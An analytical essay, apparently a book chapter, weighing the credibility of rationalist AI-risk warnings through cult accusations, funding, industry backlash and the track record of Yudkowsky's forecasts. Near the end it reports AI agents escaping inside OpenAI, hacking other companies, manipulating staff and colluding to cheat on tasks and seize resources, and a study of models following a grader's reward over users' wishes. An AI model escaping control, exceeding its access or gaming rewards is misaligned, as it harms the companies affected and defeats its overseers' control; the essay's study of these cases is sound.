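The accusation that the rationalists are a cult is better supported than the jokes of the 2000s were. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an investigation for the magazine Asterisk, Brennan (2025) reports that the community has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups, and disclosed that they included former partners and "the dad of my kid's best friend". These ties gave Brennan unusual access, but may also have made Brennan kinder to the wider community.

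The Zizians are the most notorious of the groups. Brennan describes them as a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists and links them to six violent deaths. In Brennan's account, members stabbed their landlord with a sword and fought a gun battle with police because they believed in an obscure decision theory that required them to always escalate when threatened. A man then allegedly murdered the main witness against several members. He seems to have had little contact with Ziz, the group's central figure, beyond reading her blog. Brennan acknowledges that any account of the group's inner life is speculative, because there are no former members to interview.

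Leverage Research, an organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology, went wrong more gradually. Its researchers drew diagrams of one another's beliefs and held "debugging" sessions that could last six hours or more. They began using "demons" as a metaphor for thoughts that pass unconsciously between people, and over time many came to take the occult seriously. Staff lived, worked and dated together, and each research group kept its findings secret from the others. People with experience of Leverage told Brennan that no particular person was to blame, and that in the worst groups everyone was both victim and perpetrator.

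Life in Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, depended much more on its leader, who taught that people always act from hidden selfish motives. One interviewee thought this teaching did more harm than the group's sexual abuses or coerced drug-taking, and took a long time to trust people again. Another had been stuck in a dead-end job until the leader put him in charge of a dozen people and he discovered that he was good at managing them.

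Most rationalists have experienced nothing like this. Brennan calls the community "remarkably functional", and former residents of Benton House, its first shared home, remember learning to drive and finding programming jobs there. Groups tended to stay healthy if they had practical goals and to become dysfunctional if they spent their time analysing one another. One interviewee suspected that rationalists were no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. This may be right, since nobody has compared the rate of abuse among rationalists with the rate in similar communities.

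The cult charge is strongest as a claim about how rationalists think. They admire people who "take ideas seriously", which means acting on whatever an argument implies, and who will break ordinary rules. Those habits helped some of them take AI and Covid-19 seriously early on, and Brennan believes they also helped lead the Zizians to violence. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both the Zizians and Leverage, said that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Brennan advises readers to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that nothing else matters. The argument that superintelligence will kill everyone is long, abstract and about something of overwhelming importance, so this advice, which comes from a member of the community, is a good reason to be careful with it.

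As a remedy, the same advice suggests testing each step against the outside world and asking people who are not friends. Engineers can test some of the claims about AI on existing systems, but Leverage had no comparable way to discover that its demons were imaginary.

### FTX and the claim of bought opinion

Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged effective altruism's reputation more than any other event. He had promised to give away his fortune, but in November 2023 a New York jury convicted him of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers. Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues used longtermism to excuse their crimes, reasoning that the lives of trillions of future people could outweigh almost any present harm. Goertzel thinks blaming the whole movement would be unfair, but does not consider its connection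 to the fraud a coincidence.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan replies that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement contains some people who do evil things. This is a fair answer to the claim that the movement approved of fraud, but it does not excuse its leaders for failing to notice that one of their largest donors was a criminal. They had asked the public to trust their judgement about distant dangers, yet they missed one close to them. The failure shows that effective altruists were poor at detecting fraud, though perhaps no worse than FTX's professional investors, who had more experience and also missed it.

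The dates make it unlikely that donors bought the community's opinions. Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for about two decades before FTX's Future Fund opened, and many researchers chose the subject when it paid poorly. Funding more often influences a field by determining which sincere people can afford to work in it. Donors who fear AI pay for fellowships, forums and research institutes, and their grantees then publish reasons to fear AI. Each grantee may be honest, but a reader who counts a hundred of them as a hundred independent sources will overestimate the support for the warning.

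Members of the community have also worried about these incentives. In 2019 Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, published "The AI Timelines Scam". As Davis summarises it, she argued that people had an incentive to invent reasons for expecting AGI soon, because this made their projects look important.

### Fear as marketing

Another theory is that the warnings are advertising. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accused the technology industry of persuading the press to "hyperventilate" over doomsday talk with almost no basis in reality. Bode is a journalist who covers the industry critically and asks readers for subscriptions. He accepted that people's rushed use of bad AI could kill on a large scale. He also accused reporters of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness, but the rationalists' argument does not require an AI to be aware of anything.

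In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander separates three versions of the corporate-plot theory. In the first, companies want customers to think that a product able to kill everyone must also be good at office work. In the second, they want to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. In the third, they hope for "regulatory capture", in which the government decides that only a few large, well-connected companies can be trusted with AI and bans their competitors.

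He rejects all three. He points out that researchers outside the companies, who make up most of those in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, are worried too. Company leaders such as Dario Amodei gave the same warnings before they had companies, and people who left the companies still give them. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent. Coxon had even less reason to advertise Anthropic. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he left before his shares vested, so he would gain nothing if his statements raised the company's value.

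Alexander has a stake in the question, since he is the rationalists' best-known blogger and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid progress towards superintelligence. His evidence is still strong enough to refute the claim that companies invented the fear. The history of regulation also counts against the third version. If companies wanted to use safety rules against small rivals, they should have welcomed California's SB 1047, which spared developers of cheaper models, but the largest companies opposed it.

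A weaker version of the theory survives, because a sincere belief can also be useful. An executive who honestly fears superintelligence may find that saying so impresses investors and makes the company seem responsible. Gebru and Torres make a similar point when they accuse companies of calling themselves safety organisations while selling unsafe products. A company's commercial interest is a good reason to distrust its claim that it should be the one to build the technology, but it does not make the technology less dangerous.

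### The backlash of autumn 2026

Coxon's critics combined several of these charges. Goertzel, an AGI developer who had disputed the Singularity Institute's warnings in 2010, published his essay a week after the resignation. He had at first accepted the story of a programmer alarmed by his own work, but after his son looked into it, he decided that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" backed by an experienced network.

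Goertzel's evidence was mostly biographical. In 2021, before working on advanced AI, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in technology and politics, which had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. The next year he reportedly won a $20,159 scholarship from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. Goertzel took the figure from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities, and conceded that it was "online gossip at this point". He also cited 80,000 Hours, which had long advised people to join AI companies and change them from within.

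Given this background, Coxon was probably worried before he joined Anthropic, so his fear is weaker evidence that the work there was alarming than the same fear would be in an engineer with no prior opinion. Goertzel went further and called the resignation part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy", but his essay contains no message or plan showing that anyone else organised it. He also thought Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt and his technical skill real. Even a planned resignation can be sincere, and Coxon resigned about two months before his shares would have vested.

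Others called the whole alarm a "psyop", short for psychological operation. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) investigated who was spreading this idea. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 tweets by keyword, identified dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising the model-testing organisation METR. All nine rose sharply after Coxon resigned and Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay in favour of slowing AI development.

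Johnston found that accounts with ties to the industry or the White House had written or amplified much of the material. They included accounts of people linked to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and to Leading the Future, which the firm helps fund. The White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". But some of the most active critics had no known connection to the industry, and a few were on the left and dismissed the warnings as corporate hype.

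Johnston's evidence shows that people with a financial or political interest in avoiding regulation promoted the backlash. It is weaker evidence that they coordinated it, because many people reacting to the same news would also produce a sudden burst of similar posts. He selected accounts for promoting the backlash, so his data cannot show what share of all critics had industry ties. He also has a side in the dispute, as the founder of the Midas Project, which campaigns for AI companies to be more accountable. He acknowledged that well-funded groups were also promoting the warnings and that those groups deserved scepticism.

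Johnston's findings weaken the theory that the industry wanted the public to be afraid, since some of its richest members were paying to calm people down. The findings do not refute the critics, just as Goertzel's do not refute Coxon, because an investor in AI may have a good argument that existing liability law is enough.

### How independent were Hinton and Bengio?

Defenders of the warning often answer attacks on the rationalists by citing Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who reached similar conclusions without belonging to the community. How much their agreement adds depends on how independently they reached those conclusions. In the earlier example, one witness who triples the odds raises an estimate of 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. A second witness of the same quality raises it to about 32 per cent if fully independent of the first, but leaves it at 14 per cent if only repeating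 what the first said.

Hinton and Bengio fall in between. They did not owe their careers or reputations to the rationalists, and they understood neural networks better than Yudkowsky did. Hinton's fear that many copies of one network could pool what they learn came from his own research. Alexander describes both men as unaffiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google for about a decade before leaving in 2023 to speak freely. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent.

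Both men had also been exposed to the rationalists' ideas for years. They signed the open letter that came out of the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. When they explained in 2023 why a machine might seek control, they used an argument the community had long been making. They are best seen as expert reviewers who could have found a fatal flaw in that argument and believed they had not. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with them, examined much the same argument and rejected it. He now runs an AI company, which gives him an interest in the outcome, but anyone who discounts his view for that reason should also discount Amodei's.

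Turing, Wiener and Good were more independent, because they raised parts of the argument decades before the community existed. Turing in 1951 and Wiener in 1960 did not predict that machines would wipe people out. In 1965 Good wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but in 1998 he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", as James Barrat recounts in *Our Final Invention* (2013). Outsiders still give much more support to the view that AI could be catastrophic than to Yudkowsky's near certainty that it will be. Hinton's highest estimate was 50 per cent, and the median researcher surveyed in 2023 gave 5 per cent.

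## Which early warnings have held up

A group's past predictions are a better guide to its reliability than its donors or its strangest members. The rationalists have made predictions about technology since the 1990s, and some have now proved right or wrong.

A warning can be early without being right or useful. People may warn of a danger first because they have better foresight, or because they believe in dangers too readily. A warning can also be right but too vague to act on, or useful even if its details are wrong. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI in 2016 partly because MIRI had described the alignment problem so early, although Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted much of MIRI's research.

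Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, wrote the best-known critique of Yudkowsky's record. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. A year later, a LessWrong member reviewed the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky claim by claim in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Both quote the original texts, several of which appear below.

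| Claim | Original text and date | Verdict by December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, and then superhuman AI, would arrive by about 2010 | Yudkowsky on nanotechnology, 1999: "no later than 2010". His institute on its AI, 2001: "probably around 2008 or 2010" | Failed | Neither arrived |
| Neural networks were an unpromising route | Yudkowsky, October 2013: they had fallen behind other methods | Failed | Every leading AI system uses them |
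| A small project could leap ahead suddenly | Yudkowsky, 2011: "a brain in a box in a basement" | Failed so far on size; undecided on speed | Large companies with vast computing power lead the field |
| Powerful AI could come sooner than most experts thought | Yudkowsky, by 2013: "I don't know which decade and you don't know either" | Partly borne out | Recent progress beat most forecasts, but the early claim was vague |
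| Developers would race and neglect safety | MIRI, 2013: a careless project might finish before a careful one | Borne out on racing; partly on neglect | Companies compete openly, but also employ safety researchers |
| AI systems would pursue unintended goals | Yudkowsky, 2012: a program would pursue whatever its mathematics rewarded | Borne out | Experiments, and the escapes of summer 2026 |
| Human values would be hard to instil | MIRI, 2013: they are complex, and leaving one out could be disastrous | Undecided | Some training carries over to new situations, but much does not |

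Nobody can check the central warning, that a superintelligence would kill everyone. If it came true, nobody would be left to record it, and human survival so far is not evidence against it because nobody has built a superintelligence. People can only check the steps that are supposed to lead to that outcome.

### Forecasts with dates

In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, feared nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) more than AI. He thought someone was virtually certain to misuse it and that it could destroy the planet, so he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. Garfinkel believes this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute, which would explain why an organisation known for warning about superintelligence began by trying to build one.

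By 2001 the institute expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, though it called the date a guess that depended on funding. It also planned a new programming language, Flare, which it described as "really good". Garfinkel knew of no promising later work that built on the institute's design for a superhuman mind.

Some readers thought it unfair to bring up such old forecasts. Yudkowsky had disowned his work from before 2003, and one reader compared the nanotechnology scare to a foolish high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that people don't usually found an organisation around the thesis of a school essay and spend years working on it. He also thought the old forecast closely resembled Yudkowsky's current one, since both times Yudkowsky was very confident that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

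The resemblance is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's near certainty, but two forecasts from his early twenties are a small sample. Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and expected a full list to make Yudkowsky look better. He later admitted that he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's long experience of the subject against his mistakes. He also said he might drop an example about "coherence arguments", which are meant to show that a capable agent will behave as if it were maximising a single formula. Other researchers had persuaded him that Yudkowsky might have been making a more modest claim.

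Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to Garfinkel's method. He ranked Yudkowsky among the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who break new ground. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted people to correct for that and still take his ideas very seriously. He gave a numerical example. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of the claims behind his research, while other researchers give them 10 per cent. Someone could halve Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, then give him 30 per cent of the weight and the others 70 per cent:

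0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

The estimate roughly doubles, from 10 to 20.5 per cent. Ngo thought a difference of that size would rarely change a donor's decision in such an uncertain field.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, answered that some decisions depend heavily on the exact figure. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at about 99.99 per cent. Anyone who believed that should see almost no value in work to prevent extinction from a pandemic, because it would matter in only one case in 10,000. For someone who put the chance at 50 per cent, such work would lose only half its value.

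Ngo's argument is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but not to adopt his probabilities. Ngo also pointed out that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, but this is weak support for those views because many of its members formed their own partly by reading him. Garfinkel also took the danger seriously. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percentage terms, and called that "extremely high".

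### Faster than most people expected

After the failures of the early 2000s, the rationalists gave fewer firm dates. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century, but neither claimed to know when. Their view was close to those of the experts Alexander Kruel interviewed from 2011. The rationalists' judgement looks better than that of researchers, such as Rodney Brooks, who thought the danger too remote to worry about.

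Recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94 per cent by September.

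AI researchers made an even larger error about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

Todd gave two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread the early scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, so scores can be low even when improvement is rapid. But he and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now.

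Rationalists' later detailed forecasts were more accurate than Yudkowsky's from around 2000. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario in which text predictors become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reason, and then work as agents. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) judges that the technical predictions held up but most of those about politics and culture did not.

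Kokotajlo also co-wrote *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. At that rate, a year of events in the scenario takes about 16 months. This is impressive for a forecast that many people thought wild, but Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own forecast, and the scenario's most dramatic years have not yet arrived.

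### Who won the debate with Hanson

The 2008 debate is a fairer test than a list of one man's mistakes, because Hanson and Yudkowsky took opposite sides on the same questions. They argued about "FOOM", a fast rise in a single AI's abilities as it improves itself. Yudkowsky meant a rise that would take weeks or hours, after which the AI could quickly make advances that would take people decades. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the predictions for which the next 15 years provided strong evidence, and puts Hanson slightly ahead.

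Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cyc, a project to make a computer intelligent by entering millions of facts by hand. Hanson thought it was promising, but modern AI does not use it. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before anyone copied a human brain into a computer, while Hanson thought the copy was slightly more likely to come first. Machine learning has since progressed much faster than brain copying, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes, so much of Hanson's picture of the future now looks dated.

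Hanson was closer to right than Yudkowsky about whether one project could leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky argued that AI systems would struggle to share what they had learned, because each would in effect think in its own language, and that an improvement to one system would rarely help another. Hanson expected designs to become more alike, as they had in other industries, and sharing to become easier. Most leading systems now use the transformer design, and engineers often reuse parts of one trained network in another. An improvement to the transformer can help with speech, images and text.

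They disagreed about hardware too. Yudkowsky wrote that he expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", and estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as clever as a human's. Hanson thought AI succeeded mainly when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. From 2012 to 2020 the computing power used in leading projects doubled about every six months, a total increase of about 65,000 times. That growth would have surprised Yudkowsky much more than Hanson.

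The disagreement over the value of accumulated human knowledge is harder to judge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a good design could do without human knowledge. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress in this way. Language models, which are far more general than AlphaGo Zero, learn from a large share of everything people have written.

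Yudkowsky believes his side of the debate with Hanson has held up better. He has said that he argued for general abilities while Hanson expected each skill to need its own training, and that GPT-3 proved him right. The reviewer could not find in the text the example Yudkowsky remembered, about humans having no special part of the brain for designing cars. Yudkowsky did write that an AI good enough for one difficult human job would be able to learn many others, but he said little about whether its design would be simple. Neither side should claim much credit, because people still dispute what the forecasts meant 15 years later.

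The review dates from 2023, and newer evidence strengthens Yudkowsky's case on speed. METR, a testing organisation given access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. I. J. Good described this mechanism, in which AI speeds up AI research, in 1965, and Yudkowsky relied on it in 2008.

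But twice as fast is still far from FOOM, since fitting ten years of progress into one month would require research to go 120 times as fast. In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* against the widespread belief that self-improving AI would suddenly take off. Paul Christiano, who had taken over from Hanson as the leading defender of gradual change, became more worried. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports him saying in November that very rapid progress was likely soon and that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. If Christiano is right, Yudkowsky will have been closer on speed but still wrong about the basement, because the companies involved have thousands of staff and enormous numbers of chips.

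Yudkowsky's mistakes about neural networks and hardware also made the work of his institute, MIRI, less useful. It spent years on mathematical theories of ideal agents while the field moved to trained networks. Open Philanthropy's advisers had pointed out this weakness in 2016.

### Races, goals and values

The rationalists' warnings about how developers and AI systems would behave have held up better than their forecasts about how people would build AI. The race that MIRI feared in 2013 was obvious by 2023, when Google rushed out a rival to ChatGPT. Jacob Coxon cited the race when he resigned from Anthropic. The prediction was partly self-fulfilling, because fear that Google would develop AI unsafely helped to start OpenAI.

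Whether the companies neglect safety depends on the standard used to judge them. Anthropic has one of the largest safety teams in the field, but Coxon thought the team's work was inadequate. MIRI's distinction between careful and careless projects has also proved too simple, since Anthropic's founders set out to be careful and now lead one of the main competing companies.

The most striking evidence that AI systems pursue aims nobody gave them comes from the summer of 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. In July the agents hacked into other companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people instead. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe swarms of OpenAI's agents working together to cheat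 on their tasks and get resources and internet access. OpenAI disclosed the attack at the end of July, and METR's investigation in August showed it was worse than the first announcements had implied.

Yudkowsky and Soares are not neutral, since the incident supports their book's argument, but OpenAI and Hugging Face both published their own accounts. The agents' behaviour fits the rationalists' claim that resources are useful for almost any goal. The incident does not show that a first failure will be final, because people survived it and investigated it. That claim remains untested, since systems much more capable than their makers might leave people no chance to do either.

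Experiments suggest how training can produce unwanted goals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that the grader used in training rewarded one behaviour and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded, which is close to what Yudkowsky predicted in 2012. Because the researchers created the conflict on purpose, the result shows which way training pushed the model but not how often a finished product would go against its users' wishes.

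It is less clear whether human values are hard to instil. Bostrom and his critic Ernest Davis disagreed about whether a machine that understood an instruction would also act on it. Language models can usually work out what people mean, which has proved easier to achieve than many rationalists expected. It is harder to get the models to act on that understanding in every situation.

Two publications by Anthropic staff offer conflicting evidence. In one, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas, although advising someone on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on examples that closely resembled the test also improved the test scores, but not the results of separate audits. Learning reasons seems to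 have improved the models' behaviour more broadly than practising the right answers did.

In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He explained that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, since one method can succeed even if most are unreliable. They count against both the view that giving an AI good values is nearly hopeless and the view that it happens easily. Neither can show whether partly successful training would be enough for a superintelligence, which was the main subject of MIRI's claim that values are fragile.

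### Pinker and Alexander

Much of this evidence came up in a public argument in the autumn of 2026 between Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for arguing that human life has greatly improved. Pinker's side began with his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In an extract published in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he complained that when pessimists have to admit that life is getting better, they predict a catastrophe instead. He said they compare humanity to a man who falls off a roof and says "So far so good" as he passes each floor. Pinker treated the robot uprising as a fear of this kind.

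Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on 20 September 2026, after a series of social media posts by Pinker. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He praised Alexander but repeated that most stories of AI doom were "preposterous", starting with the paperclip maximiser. Alexander answered on 6 October, and Pinker replied at much greater length on 23 November.

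Pinker and Alexander disagreed first about intelligence. Pinker accused people worried about AI of treating intelligence as a single quantity that could rise from animals to people and on to an all-knowing machine. He thought any intelligent system was a mechanism that solved some problems well and others badly, and that it could learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 was plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models would be more intelligent still. He saw no good reason to expect progress to stop just before the human level. He added that mental abilities tend to be correlated in people, rats and other animals, and also in AI models, where those that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

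Alexander has the stronger argument about whether one AI can be more intelligent than another, but his evidence does not remove the limit Pinker described. An AI can prove a theorem by thinking, as OpenAI's model did, but it cannot discover how a new drug affects patients unless someone tests the drug. This limit makes a sudden takeover less likely, though still possible, because people would have more time to notice a problem if a superintelligence needed many slow experiments.

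Alexander also attacked Pinker's predictions. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* records a 2022 discussion that both men joined, in which Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities. Earlier models had failed simple problems, such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Pinker guessed that larger models would still fail such problems, but GPT-4 could answer the trophy question. In 2023 Pinker observed that chatbots could not work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He doubted that the technology would improve exponentially, and has so far been wrong.

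Pinker had argued earlier that being clever does not make anyone want to depose their masters, since a mind's goals are separate from its intelligence. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him as saying that people who fear AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him as adding that despots are products of natural selection in one species of primate.

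The rationalists agree with Pinker's premise, which is their own orthogonality thesis, but conclude that an intelligent machine need not be kind. Pinker, like LeCun, needed a further argument that a machine would not seek power as a means to another goal. The agents that took resources to cheat on their tasks suggest that some machines will, even without an alpha-male psychology.

Pinker (2019) also appealed to expert opinion. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, he called the threat to human existence "completely hypothetical" and said that most AI researchers dismissed it. Calling the danger hypothetical was reasonable in 2019, but the claim about researchers was doubtful even then, because the median respondent to Katja Grace's 2016 survey had not ruled out a catastrophe.

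Émile Torres objected that Pinker's list of unworried experts included Stuart Russell, who was worried. Pinker replied that Russell had listed five ways in which people would manage the risks, and took these as reasons to think the fears ill-conceived. But such precautions are reassuring only if people take them, and expecting people to manage a risk doesn't imply that the risk was never real.

By November, Alexander and Pinker disagreed less than their tone suggested. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, noted that both thought AI dangerous and wanted governments to regulate it but not ban it. They still disagreed sharply about extinction. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker mocked the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and noted that Alexander had put the chance of extinction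 by AI between one in five and one in three. He also pointed out that 2027, which *AI 2027* had treated as the single most likely year when it was published, was only six weeks away.

The new year will not settle the dispute. The scenario places the killing in mid-2030, and its authors' median dates were later than 2027. Even if everyone is alive in 2031, that will not prove wrong a forecaster who gave extinction a one-in-five chance, since that forecaster thought survival more likely.
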